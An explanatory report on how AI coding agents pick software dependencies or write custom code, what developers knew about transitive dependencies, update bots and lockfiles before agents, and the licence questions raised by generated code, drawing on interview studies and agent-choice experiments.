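# AI coding agents' choice of software dependencies and what people still know about their own software

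## What software is made of, and what it means to know

A coding agent is an AI system that plans a programming task, edits files and runs commands with little step-by-step direction from a person. Anthropic's *Overview* of its agent, Claude Code, similarly describes a tool that reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and connects to the developer's other tools.

Some of those commands install software that other people wrote. Programmers have long built on ready-made parts, usually packages. A package is reusable code that someone publishes under a name and a version. (People also say "library", mostly when they care more about what the code does than how it reached them.) Before agents, a person chose the packages a project used directly, even if only by copying a line from a tutorial. An agent can now choose them partway through a task, and the person who set the task may never find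 out. That person is still responsible for the software when part of it turns out to be faulty.

### From a request to a running program

Suppose someone with a small JavaScript web app types "add login to my web app" into an agent. They don't name a package or say whether visitors should sign in with a password or an existing account elsewhere, where the app should keep passwords, or how long visitors should stay signed in. The agent reads the project's files to see how the app works, then either writes the login code itself or picks a package that does the job. Say it picks login-kit (the package names in this example are made up) and runs `npm install login-kit`.

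The command contacts a registry, a public service that hosts packages and information about them. JavaScript's main registry is npm and Python's is PyPI. The installer downloads login-kit and everything it needs to work, then changes two files in the project.

One is the manifest, `package.json`, which lists the packages a project uses directly. It gains a single line, `"login-kit": "^4.2.3"`. The caret makes this a range that includes version 4.2.3 and any later release below 5.0.0. The other file is the lockfile, `package-lock.json`, which records the exact version of every package installed, so that another computer can install the same set. *What Is Under the Hood?* (Tamanna and Uddin, 2026), a study of software for the construction industry, explains why the difference matters to anyone who inspects a project from outside. A manifest may show only version ranges, and only for the packages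 the project uses directly, so a scanner without other information must work out the versions itself and can miss some packages. Its results may also differ between scans of the same files, because the registry keeps changing.

The agent then writes the code that connects login-kit to the app, including a sign-in page, some settings, and a check in front of each private page, and runs the tests. In a team, it would next open a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code, with a written description, that colleagues review before merging. The reviewer sees the new sign-in page, one new line in the manifest, and a much longer change to the lockfile that no person or agent typed. Someone working alone may skip the pull request, in which case the work ends when the agent saves the code.

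When the app starts, it loads login-kit and the packages login-kit depends on. These packages normally run with the same access to files, passwords and the network as the app's own code.

### What one line brings in

Any package that a program relies on, whether for building it or for running it, is one of its dependencies. The dependency is direct if the project's own manifest lists it, and transitive if it comes in only because another package requires it. After the agent's command, the app's dependencies might look like this:

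```
my-web-app
├── web-server 5.1.0          (there before; its own packages left out)
└── login-kit 4.2.3           (the line the agent added)
    ├── password-hash 2.0.1
    │   └── native-loader 1.3.0
    ├── session-store 3.1.4
    │   ├── cookie-format 0.7.2
    │   └── random-id 1.0.5
    └── token-sign 6.0.2
        ├── base64-text 1.5.1
        ├── time-units 2.1.3
        └── random-id 1.0.5   (the same copy as above)
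```

The one new line in the manifest added nine packages to the app. Eight of them are transitive dependencies, and five of those are two steps below anything the agent asked for. Because session-store and token-sign both depend on random-id, the structure is strictly a graph, though nearly everyone calls it a tree. Tamanna and Uddin describe a tool that detects protective equipment on building sites. It declares an image-processing package, which may in turn require packages that the tool's developers "never chose and may not know about".

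The maintainers of password-hash, not the agent, chose native-loader, perhaps years ago. When the agent picked login-kit, it accepted their choice along with those of all the other maintainers. A person who ran the same install command would have got the same nine packages, and developers were already ignorant of their transitive dependencies before agents existed.

The manifest and the lockfile do not exactly match what is in the finished product. Developers sometimes copy another project's source code into their own repository, which is called vendoring, and agents can do the same. A package copied this way does not have to appear in either file. A lockfile also usually includes development dependencies, such as testing tools, that help people build the software but normally never reach its users.

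### What counts as knowing

Most people would agree that developers should know what is in their software. But "know" could mean anything from vaguely remembering a dependency's name to having read its source code, so it helps to have a definition one could test.

The person responsible for a piece of software is whoever would have to act if one of its components failed. In a company this may be a team lead, and for the small web app it is whoever typed the request. We can test what that person knows about a component by asking whether the software includes it, which version it uses, why that component was chosen, and who maintains it.

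Each answer falls into one of three levels. At the first, the person can give the answer from memory. At the second, they can find it in a record within minutes. A limit of ten minutes would be reasonable; the exact number is arbitrary, but some limit is needed because a determined engineer with a free week can reconstruct a great deal. At the third, nobody can recover the answer because no record contains it and no one remembers it.

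A fair test would include some packages that the software does not contain, because otherwise a person who says yes to every name would look very well informed. The tester should also check unaided answers against the files. A confident wrong answer is worse than "I don't know", because someone who is sure that the app does not use random-id has no reason to look.

For the web app, a month after the agent finished, the answers might come out like this:

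| Question | login-kit (direct) | native-loader (two steps down) |
|---|---|---|
| Is it there? | The owner may remember the name; the manifest lists it | The lockfile lists it |
| Which version? | 4.2.3, from the lockfile | 1.3.0, from the lockfile |
| Why this one? | In the pull request or the saved agent session, if either exists and gives a reason | Because password-hash requires it; its maintainers' reasons may be on record somewhere, or not |
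| Who looks after it? | The registry page names a publisher; perhaps nobody on the project has the job of updating it | A different publisher; again perhaps nobody on the project |

It is easy to find out whether a project includes a package and which version it uses, because the installer records both, whether a person or an agent ran it. There is little reason to memorize the version number, but people need to be able to find it quickly when an advisory comes out. An advisory is a published notice that certain versions of a package have a known vulnerability. Even then, a person needs a reason to look. They might recognize the package's name, or a tool might compare the project's list with new advisories and alert them.

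The reason for choosing a dependency is the information most likely to be lost for good, because an ordinary install command doesn't record it. A developer who chose login-kit could explain why, at least until they forgot or changed jobs. If an agent chose it, any reason it had was part of a working session that may not have been saved. Without the session, someone can still ask the model why login-kit was a good idea and will probably get a fluent reply, but the model will be making a new argument rather than recalling the original reason.

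"Who looks after it" covers both the outside maintainer who publishes new versions and the person on the project who notices those versions and decides whether to take them. A component can have the first without the second.

Even the easy questions can go unanswered. Tamanna and Uddin collected 904 construction-related repositories from GitHub, took a snapshot of each, extracted the manifests and lockfiles, and ran a scanner that matches package versions against a public database of advisories. The scan, the quickest way to look up an answer, ran to completion for only 494 of them, or 54.6%. A failed outside scan doesn't prove that a project's own developers couldn't have found the answer, and construction software may not be typical.

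Of the 494 projects, 395 (80%) contained at least one package version with a published advisory. An advisory match does not establish that an attacker could reach the faulty code in that program, so 80% is not the share of projects in danger. But the maintainers of most of these projects have reason to check whether an affected package is present, and in which version. Two families of packages accounted for vulnerable versions in about 70% of the affected repositories. That is mildly encouraging, since people could understand much of their exposure by knowing a few components well.

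### How much of the code agents write

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Before the research preview of Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The figure covers lines merged into production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have estimated 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

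Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that 75% of the company's new code was AI-generated. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives earlier figures of 25% in 2024 and 50% in the fall of 2025. Google's engineers approve this code before it is added to the codebase.

AI companies that sell these tools are not representative of the industry, and nobody has measured the industry as a whole, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out. The closest available figure comes from a Sonar survey, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated from memory that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. By October, Fraga's *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (2026) reported Pichai's view that the percentage no longer means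 much and that Google now tracks productivity and quality.

The percentages of code written by agents also don't show how many of a company's dependencies agents chose, because they measure code that went into the company's own repositories. When an agent installs a package, the repository may gain one line in the manifest and some more in the lockfile, however much code the package contains.

The figures do show how little code people now write themselves, and they are reading less of it too. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, describes the way code review used to work as a lucky accident. Senior engineers read code faster than junior engineers wrote it, so reviewers kept up, and the team learned how the whole system fitted together by reading one another's changes. Agents, however, write code faster than anyone can read it. In Anthropic's main repository, the number of changes merged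 each day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September.

That count comes from Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, an account of a neighbouring repository that Osmani helped to write. According to Wang, code review serves both to find faults before they ship and to build a shared understanding of the code. The Claude Code team has automated most of the reading. Claude checks a change before any colleague sees it, automated reviewers check it again, and a classifier then decides by risk whether zero, one or two people must approve it, though some parts of the code always need a person. The team aims for most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author.

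By the team's own measures, the fault-finding has gone well. Between June and September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. But the rate of undone changes is a poor measure of the other job, because a team could ship steadily better software that fewer of its members could describe. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, though perhaps nobody ever does in a sizeable project. In a remark published by the company, one Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is one person talking about work in general rather than packages, but it is a fair description of failing the unaided test.

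### Less awareness, or awareness in another place

The central question is whether delegating work to agents has made people less aware of their software or shifted what they know from memory to records. If it has shifted, the owner of the web app has forgotten login-kit, or never noticed it, but can find all the answers within minutes in the lockfile and the pull request, and those answers may be better than what the owner would have remembered. In a test like the one described above, unaided answers would then get worse while looked-up answers stayed the same or improved.

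If people have in fact become less aware of what their software depends on, the answers they look up would get worse too. This should show first in answers about why a dependency was chosen and who looks after it, because no installer provides that information, and there would be more questions that nobody could answer. The effect may vary, since a company with automated reviewers and a written description of every change is in a very different position from someone with one app, no pull requests and a chat window they have since closed.

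Either result would also need to be compared with what developers knew about their software when they chose every direct dependency themselves. If they could not say what was in it even then, they never had some of the knowledge they now appear to have lost.

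## What developers knew about their dependencies before agents

In the studies below, researchers counted dependencies, tracked how projects updated them, and interviewed developers about how they chose them. None of the studies used the simplest test of what developers knew, which would be to give them a list of packages and ask which ones their software contained, so their knowledge has to be inferred. Most of the data are from 2017 to 2022, before coding agents were widely used, and the counts may be well out of date.

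### How many packages there were to know about

Decan, Mens and Grosjean (2017), in *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems*, compared the package registries of seven programming languages, which together held more than 830,000 packages. They counted both direct and transitive dependencies. In January 2017, packages that depended on anything at all usually declared very little. The median was two direct dependencies in the registries for Rust (Cargo), JavaScript (npm) and .NET (NuGet). But half of these packages needed at least 41 others in Cargo, 21 in npm and 27 in NuGet, once everything further down the tree was included. (The totals count the direct dependencies too, which hardly matters when there are two of them.)

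The ratio of transitive to direct dependencies was two to three times lower in the other four ecosystems, so the problem was less severe there. It was bad in JavaScript, where more than half of the npm packages that no other package depended on had a dependency tree at least five levels deep. These are published packages rather than finished applications, and an application that uses several of them will usually have more dependencies.

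Decan and colleagues judged, without measuring it, that maintainers usually knew their direct dependencies, because they had declared them, but had a "much less clear idea" of the rest. This fits what happened in March 2016, when left-pad, a package only a few lines long, disappeared from npm. Its disappearance broke more than 5,000 packages that relied on it directly or through other packages, and some of their maintainers had not known that they depended on it.

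Interviews suggest the same. Pashchenko, Vu Duc and Massacci (2020), in *A Qualitative Study of Dependency Management and Its Security Implications*, interviewed 25 developers in nine countries. Eight of them found it hard to control large numbers of transitive dependencies, according to the longer account in Vu Duc's *Towards Understanding and Securing the OSS Supply Chain* (2022). Developers who struggle to control a package may still know that it is there, but these eight probably could not have listed all of their dependencies.

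### Old versions and missed warnings

The often-repeated figure of 81.5% for outdated dependencies is an average over library versions, according to the body of the paper it comes from, *Do Developers Update Their Library Dependencies?* (Kula, German and colleagues, 2017). The paper's abstract gives it as the share of projects that kept outdated dependencies, and later researchers repeat it in that form, including He, He and colleagues (2022) in *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice*.

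Kula and colleagues tracked how many programs in 4,659 GitHub projects used each of 2,736 Java library versions over time, excluding the latest version of each library. At the end of the study, the number of programs using one of these older versions was, on average, 81.5% of its peak. The share of projects with at least one outdated dependency is a different measure and could well be higher.

People can also keep an old version while knowing that a new one exists. JUnit 3.8.1, an old release of a popular testing library, had lost none of its 342 users. The researchers attribute this to newer releases needing a newer version of Java, which would have made upgrading a lot of work.

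To find out whether developers knew about vulnerabilities, the researchers identified 120 projects that had not reacted to one of five security advisories, found a way to contact 64 of them, and got 16 replies. Eleven of the 16 (69%) had not known about the vulnerability. The sample is tiny and includes only projects that had not reacted, so the 69% doesn't generalize to all developers. It is better evidence of why projects stayed exposed, which was often that nobody had noticed the vulnerability. Eleven projects, mostly the same ones, updated the library after hearing from the researchers.

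One developer knew about a vulnerability and had already fixed it in another project, but "didn't connect two dots". The developer lacked only the first of the four answers, that the software contained the package. The same developer added that the vulnerability didn't really apply because the project used the library only for testing. Using a library only for testing is often a good reason to leave it alone. Pashchenko, Plate and colleagues (2018), in *Vulnerable Open Source Dependencies*, examined the 200 Java libraries that the software company SAP used most, and found that about 20% of their dependencies with a known vulnerability were not included in the finished product. Some of the apparent neglect in the update figures was probably sound judgement.

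### How people said they chose libraries

Developers knew more about the packages they had picked themselves, or at least they could talk about them. Larios Vargas, Aniche and colleagues (2020), in *Selecting Third-Party Libraries*, interviewed 16 developers from 11 companies about libraries they had recently chosen, drew up a list of 26 factors, and had 115 other people rate how much each one influenced their own choices. Some of the ratings were:

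| Factor | High influence | No influence |
|---|---|---|
| Maturity and stability | 62% | 0% |
| Ease of use | 55% | 3% |
| Documentation | 51% | 1% |
| Licence | 45% | 11% |
| Active maintenance | 44% | 7% |
| Security | 39% | 4% |
| Popularity | 30% | 10% |
| How well tested it is | 11% | 18% |

Popularity probably mattered more than its place in the table suggests. Most interviewees mentioned it, and one used the number of other packages that relied on a library as a sign of its stability. Some of the 62% for maturity may therefore reflect popularity.

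Most interviewees followed no set procedure unless their company imposed one, but they described roughly two stages. They searched for candidates and rejected most of them based on things they could check without trying the library, such as popularity, documentation, recent activity and the licence. Then they built something small with each of the rest to learn whether it was pleasant to use, fast enough, and a good fit for the rest of the program. The process wasn't always this orderly, and one senior engineer told the researchers, "Our decisions are more based on emotions."

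The 26 factors do not include reading the library's source code. The closest are the amount of code in the library and how well its developers test it. Vu Duc reports much the same from the 25 interviews. Fourteen developers named GitHub as their main source of information, where they might look at a project's stars (roughly how many people have bookmarked it), its contributors, or how often the code changed. Four were interested in the style of the code. Only three said outright that they considered security when choosing a library, and company policy required all three to. Some companies also kept a pool of libraries that someone, usually not the developer who went on to use them, had already checked for security problems and bugs.

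Wermke, Klemmer and colleagues conducted a later set of 25 interviews, in 2022, for *Always Contribute Back*. Sixteen people mentioned downloads, stars or some other measure of popularity, and eight mentioned a library's security record. All of these samples are small, and people may describe their choices as more orderly than they were. Tanzil, Uddin and Barcomb interviewed another 24 professionals for *How do people decide?* (2024) and still described how people select libraries as relatively unknown.

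Developers often chose a direct dependency for reasons like "it had a lot of stars, and it worked when I tried it". Such a reason is fairly shallow but still usable, because a colleague can check whether the library is still popular and still works.

The colleague would first have to be told the reason, though. Fourteen of the people Wermke and colleagues interviewed said their projects had no specific documentation or guidance for open source components, and only one mentioned keeping a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of everything in the software. Some thought their developers were experienced enough not to need such documentation. Another liked the idea, "because it's not always going to be me". In several of the companies Vu Duc describes, a software architect or another experienced developer chose components for everyone, so most of the team never knew the reason first-hand.

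### The first delegation: update bots

Years before agents, developers had begun to let software decide which dependency updates to propose. An update bot such as GitHub's Dependabot watches for new versions of the packages a project uses and opens a pull request for each one. A person then decides whether to merge it.

In 2017, Mirhosseini and Parnin studied an early bot called Greenkeeper and found that projects with automated pull requests updated their dependencies 1.6 times as often as projects without them, but merged only about a third of the requests. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) recounts that developers worried updates would break their code and struggled to understand how an update would affect their project.

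A few years later, developers were much more willing to update. Runzhi He and colleagues collected 502,752 routine Dependabot pull requests, not counting security fixes, from 1,823 projects. Developers merged 70% of them, half of those within about four hours. The sample somewhat overstates how often developers accept the bot's pull requests, because it includes only projects that had already merged at least ten of them.

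It is hard to tell how many of these updates anyone read. The researchers found human activity on 72% of Dependabot's pull requests, but that could mean adding a label or telling the bot to redo its work. Other tools merged 8% of the pull requests automatically, perhaps after somebody had looked at a few of them. In a survey of 131 developers from these projects, about 85% agreed that they respond fast when they can merge an update safely, and many took "safely" to mean that the project's tests had passed. "I almost never have to look at Dependabot PRs because I have tests," wrote one. Tests can show that an app still works after an update, but they aren't designed to show what else has changed inside the package. GitHub declined to build automatic merging into Dependabot, arguing that malicious packages could then spread without any maintainer's supervision.

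The bots also sent many pull requests, with a median of 204 per project in the study. While 31% of developers said that Dependabot often opened more than they could handle, 47% said that it didn't. But 336 projects had made the bot check less often, and 206 (11.3%) had dropped it altogether. Only 27 of those 206 gave a reason, and nine of the 27 complained about the notifications. Developers report the same problem with tools that scan for vulnerable components. The 20 developers interviewed for *Context Matters*, by Lin, Gowda and colleagues, described a flood of alerts. Still, 141 of the 206 projects that dropped Dependabot moved to another bot or automated their updates in some other way.

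Automated updates may not have left people knowing less about their software. Some developers used Dependabot only for notifications and did the updates by hand, and one said that it was noisy but "makes me aware of my dependencies". In 613 JavaScript projects, the average dependency was 49 days behind its latest version when the project adopted Dependabot and 25 days behind three months later, although the gap was already shrinking before adoption. Fewer people may have remembered which version they were using, but a pull request recorded the change.

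In that example, moving knowledge from memory to records worked out fairly well. It was also an easy case, because Dependabot proposed new versions of packages that a project already had, and somebody else had already decided that the project needed login-kit.

### Which of the four questions developers could answer

Before agents, developers could probably name their main direct dependencies from memory, but few of the transitive ones. The evidence about transitive dependencies is consistent but indirect. It consists of a judgement by researchers, the left-pad incident and some complaints in interviews.

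Developers could always look up which version of a dependency they were using. The 15 developers interviewed for *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (2025), all of whom knew lockfiles well, generally trusted them. But the replies to Kula and colleagues showed that developers did not necessarily know when a version had a published vulnerability.

The person who had chosen a direct dependency could usually say why. When choosing a package, people often checked whether it had an active outside maintainer. Inside the project, custom could decide who was responsible for a dependency. One developer told Kula and colleagues that "whoever introduced the dependency is supposed to keep track of it".

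If this is right, developers lose little knowledge of transitive dependencies when an agent installs packages, because they had little to begin with. The studies also support the expectation that developers are most likely to lose knowledge of why a direct dependency was chosen, but they may overstate how much developers knew before agents. Larios Vargas and colleagues interviewed only people with at least four years' experience who had been heavily involved in choosing libraries, and steered them towards recent choices. None of the researchers checked whether team members who joined later knew why a library was there, or whether the person who chose it still remembered.

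The reason for choosing a package may not be the only knowledge lost. A developer who built a prototype with a library learned how it behaved, but someone who asks an agent for a login page can skip that step. Where whoever adds a package is expected to keep track of it, a package added by an agent may have nobody tracking it.

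## How an agent decides whether to use a package, and which one

The agent in the login-kit example added a new package, but it could have written the code itself or reused a package the project already had. Programmers call the choice between writing code and importing it "build versus buy", even though most packages are free. An agent that adds a package also has to pick a version. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) treats these choices as separate decisions that engineers have to make.

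Lulla and Zhang noted in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (June 2026) that no controlled experiment had examined what determines this choice in coding agents, and they registered a plan for one. For now, most of the evidence comes from people who gave agents the same requests many times and counted the agents' choices. The longest series of these tests is by Amplifying, a firm that studies coding agents and sells benchmarks to the makers of developer tools.

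### What goes into the choice

The exact wording of a request seems to matter fairly little. Ong and Vikati (2026) phrased each request in five ways for *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, and Claude Code chose the same tool about 76% of the time.

The language of the request can matter more. In *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose* (2026), the same researchers put 60 questions to three agents in English and in Chinese. Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 5, changed its top choice between languages for 30% of the questions, and the agents running the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 changed theirs for 47% and 61%. Some of this is noise, since the agents also changed their top choice 21%, 30% and 35% of the time, respectively, when they got the same question twice. But the Chinese answers often added a Chinese service next to the Western one, for example because Google's push notifications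 don't reach Android phones in China. None of the questions mentioned China, so the agents had guessed where the app's users lived. The guess was sensible, but someone reading only the finished code might not realize the agents had made it.

The project rules out many options. Ong's *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* quotes a version of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic supplies with every session. The prompt tells the agent to use the project's existing libraries and never to assume that a particular library is available. This should settle many choices in an established project, but an empty one has no existing libraries, so the agent falls back on what the model learned in training.

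Ong calls training data the biggest influence on what agents choose. This is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of training data. A model might also give stable answers because of later fine-tuning, or because one tool is the best. Ong and Vikati say they can't tell whether a tool wins on quality or because it appears more often in the training data.

Developers can also state a preference in an instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the agent reads before it starts. A line like "Use Zustand for state" may decide which package the agent uses (Zustand is a JavaScript library for keeping track of an app's data). Some toolmakers also reach the agent by publishing skills, which are bundles of instructions it can load, or MCP servers, which are external programs that give it extra tools. A database company's MCP server can make that company's database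 the obvious choice.

Some agents then search the web. Armature, a company that sells "growth services" to makers of developer tools, ran Claude Code, Codex and Cursor through nearly 17,000 sessions and published 5,292 of them. According to Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026), Codex searched in 94% of sessions, Cursor in 67% and Claude Code in about 30%, though Claude Code searched far more often in fields its training covered less well. An agent that doesn't search may choose whatever was popular when its training data ended. Searching can also let small details sway the choice. For example, the email service Mailgun regularly lost to a competitor, Postmark, when agents read "1-day retention" in the description of Mailgun's free plan.

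The last influence is whether the agent can finish the job alone. An agent can install most packages without help, but a hosted service usually needs a person to open an account. In one answer quoted in Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, Claude Code wrote its own login code instead of using Supabase, a hosted database and login service, because "Supabase needs an account and API keys only you can create". The agent arranged the code so that Supabase could replace its login code later.

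In that project, a React app with no server of its own, agents asked to add a login most often wrote code that keeps the login in the browser's storage. A determined visitor can get past a check that runs only in their own browser. This is reasonable as a placeholder in a test project, but the owner of a real app would need to know it is a placeholder.

### Amplifying's experiments with Claude Code

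For the February 2026 study, Ong and Vikati wrote 100 open-ended prompts in 20 categories, such as databases, payments and logins. None named a tool. Typical prompts were "add user authentication" and "i need a database, what should i use". They set up four new projects: a web app built with the JavaScript framework Next.js, a Python service, a React app and a command-line tool. They gave Claude Code each prompt three times in every project where the prompt made sense, and restored the project's files after each attempt. They collected 810 responses from each of three Claude models, 2,430 in all. Other instances of Claude Code then read the responses and found a clear main choice in 2,073.

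Custom code, meaning that the agent wrote the feature itself, was the most common choice, with 252 picks (12%). Amplifying later repeated the prompts with two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The share of custom code was:

| Category | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 categories | 11% | 11.8% | 13.7% | 20.5% | 21.4% |
| Caching | 0% | 27% | 33% | 46% | 57% |
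| Monitoring and error tracking | 12% | 24% | 32% | 35% | 42% |
| Forms | 18% | 15% | 27% | 59% | 48% |
| Logins | 52% | 50% | 42% | 50% | 64% |
| Email | 32% | 15% | 17% | 32% | 34% |
| Feature flags | 66% | 64% | 78% | 75% | 71% |

Caching means saving the result of slow work so the program doesn't have to repeat it. Feature flags are switches that turn parts of an app on or off.

Amplifying attributes the overall increase to the newer generation of models, because Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 have the same training cutoff and scored within a point of each other. The models probably weren't unaware of the alternatives, since the caching tool Redis dates from 2009 and all five would have known it. But Amplifying ran the older models in February and the newer ones months later, and Claude Code may have changed in between. The increase is also less uniform than Amplifying suggests. The figures rose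 steadily for caching and monitoring but hardly changed for feature flags, and those for email fell before returning to their starting level. The caching figures come from only two projects, with at most 30 responses per model.

The 21.4% includes answers that added packages. In February, every login that Claude Code set up in the Python project counted as custom because it used no outside login service, but the code typically used passlib and python-jose, which are both packages on PyPI. Ong and Vikati also checked 50 of the custom answers by hand and found that about 80% were clearly built from scratch and the rest were ambiguous.

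When Fable 5 did name a tool, it was often very consistent. It chose GitHub Actions, which runs tests automatically, in all 55 of its picks in that category, and the payment service Stripe in all 21. For the Next.js app, it chose the web host Vercel in all 15 deployment picks and shadcn/ui in all 11 picks for visual components. Every framework pick in the Python project was FastAPI, but this is little evidence of a preference because the project already used it. As Lulla and Zhang point out, an agent that keeps choosing the same libraries spreads their benefits and risks across many codebases at once.

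All of the projects in the test were new, so the models' own preferences could influence the choice most. A five-year-old project usually already has a database and a login system. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that when agents added dependencies in real pull requests, they mostly added testing and development tools. The test also cut conversations short. Of the 357 responses in February without a clear choice, 136 asked a clarifying question that a user would normally have answered.

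Amplifying has a commercial interest in the subject. Its customers are companies that want agents to choose their products, and it also pitches its data to investors. In its reports, Amplifying calls a hand-written cache that mentions Redis a "deferred sale". I would trust its counts more than its advice, and it publishes the data and scripts behind the counts. The counts are also becoming dated. Amplifying's list of publications to October 2026 includes no equivalent test of Claude Opus 5.5, and Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out after that, in November.

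### Codex compared with Claude Code

Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, gave OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5.3, and Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, the same 60 prompts in 12 categories. There were five new projects this time, and again three runs. The two agents had the same favourite in seven of the 12 categories, and in six of those seven it was custom code. Some of the results were:

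| Category | Codex's most common choice | Claude Code's most common choice |
|---|---|---|
| User permissions | Custom code (55%) | Custom code (81%) |
| Feature flags | Custom code (40%) | Custom code (41%) |
| Search | Custom code (31%) | PostgreSQL's built-in search (37%) |
| Text messages and notifications | Custom code (27%) | Twilio (59%) |
| Program for running JavaScript | Node.js (50%) | Bun (63%) |
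| Running code close to users | Cloudflare Workers (49%) | Vercel Edge (24%) |

Overall, Claude Code wrote its own code in 33% of answers and Codex in 28%. In the earlier test, the rate for the same model, Opus 4.6, was only 13.7%, but the categories were different, and Ong counted an answer as custom whenever the agent wrote the implementation, whatever tools it mentioned. A rate of custom code is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the agent was asked to build. The gap between agents was wider in Armature's sessions, at 19% for Claude Code and about 10% for Codex and Cursor. All three agents picked the same vendor in only 42% of cases.

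Anthropic owns Bun, and OpenAI owns Statsig, a feature-flag service that Codex chose in 27% of its answers in that category and Claude Code never chose. Ong cautions that this doesn't show deliberate steering. The later test of Chinese models supports that caution, because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which have no such tie to either company, chose Statsig in 17% to 24% of their answers and Bun in three or four out of ten. Another result from Ong and Vikati is more worrying. When asked which company's language model an app should use, Claude Code named Anthropic in all 60 answers. Kimi and GLM never named their own makers when asked in English, although they did in about half of their Chinese answers.

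### Library preferences without agent tools

Language models had strong preferences about libraries before they could install anything. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 525 Python tasks. The prompt required an external library but didn't name one. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks.

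The models especially favored NumPy, a library for numerical work. In up to 45% of the tasks for which a model imported it, the reference solution didn't use it. That doesn't prove NumPy was unnecessary. A prompt that demands a library will also lead a model to import one, but the researchers found similar preferences with less demanding prompts. The models also preferred older libraries. They used pandas, a data library from 2010, in 58% of the tasks, and never used Polars, a faster-growing alternative from 2020.

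The same models ranked libraries for five kinds of project, but for most kinds the rankings had no significant relationship to the libraries they used when they wrote the code. A model's stated choice of library may therefore be a poor predictor of what it will install.

These models are long out of date, and newer ones seem to choose older tools less often. In Amplifying's July test, Fable 5 chose the database library Drizzle 13 times for the Next.js app and the older Prisma once. Redux, for years the usual way to manage data in a React app, got no picks. Newer models may also be less likely to import a library for everything, though the two sets of tasks are too different to compare directly.

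### What "add caching" leaves behind

Amplifying published two models' answers to the prompt "add caching" from the Python project. Sonnet 4.5 proposed Redis, a separate program that stores data in memory, and asked permission to edit the files. Its plan added two packages to the manifest: the Redis client, which lets Python code talk to Redis, and python-multipart, which reads uploaded forms and has no obvious connection with caching. Fable 5 wrote a small cache in a new file, `src/cache.py`, and tested it. Amplifying describes Fable's usual cache as about forty lines long.

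A month later, the four questions about a component would have rather different answers:

| Question | Redis client | Generated cache |
|---|---|---|
| Is it there? | The manifest lists it | Only the source code shows it |
| Which version? | In the lockfile, if the project has one | It has no version, only a history of edits |
| Why this one? | In the agent's summary, if someone saved it | In the summary, and perhaps in a comment |
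| Who looks after it? | Outside maintainers publish fixes, which somebody here must install | Nobody outside the project |

A scanner that reads manifests can match an advisory about the Redis client to the app's manifest, but no one will publish an advisory about this project's `src/cache.py`. For the app with the generated cache, the scanner would correctly report one fewer component, but it might also report fewer problems, which could be misleading.

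The manifest doesn't show everything in the Redis answer either. It lists the client but not the Redis server, which somebody has to run and update separately. Sonnet's plan also included a small in-memory cache for when Redis was unavailable, and the manifest wouldn't have listed that code.

A generated cache may come with a better explanation of why it was chosen than an ordinary install does. Fable 5 explained that an in-memory cache suited a program running as a single process, and that Redis could replace it "when multiple workers exist". In the code or the summary, it named Redis as the eventual replacement for all 16 of its hand-written caches, and named a replacement product for about a third of all its custom builds. Most developers used to write down less of their reasoning than this. The explanation helps only if whoever later adds a second worker has read it. Otherwise each worker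 will keep its own cache, and users may see different data depending on which worker handles their request.

### Generated code that repeats a library

Code that an agent writes itself can still come from a library, because models memorize some of the code they were trained on. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023) found that larger models memorized more. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) reviews earlier research which found that models are more likely to output snippets that appear often in their training data. Popular libraries exist in thousands of copies, so their code is presumably among the easiest for a model to reproduce.

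If an agent reproduces code that has a copyleft licence, anyone who distributes a modified version must release it under the same terms. Importing a package also brings licence duties, as *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) notes, but a package normally states its licence, while reproduced code may come without one. *CodeGenLink* (2025) describes a tool that searches the web for code resembling a generated snippet and reports the licence it finds, although only a few of the links it returns are likely to be the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a method that looks for the source in a known training corpus, which outsiders usually don't have for commercial models.

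Agents can now do much more than repeat a snippet. In March 2026, Dan Blanchard used a coding agent to rewrite from scratch a Python library he maintains, chardet, which detects how a text file is encoded. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the rewrite took about five working days and made the library up to 48 times faster. Blanchard then released the new version under the permissive MIT licence instead of the old copyleft one. Mark Pilgrim, the library's original author, objected that the rewrite was not independent of the old code because Blanchard had worked on that code for years.

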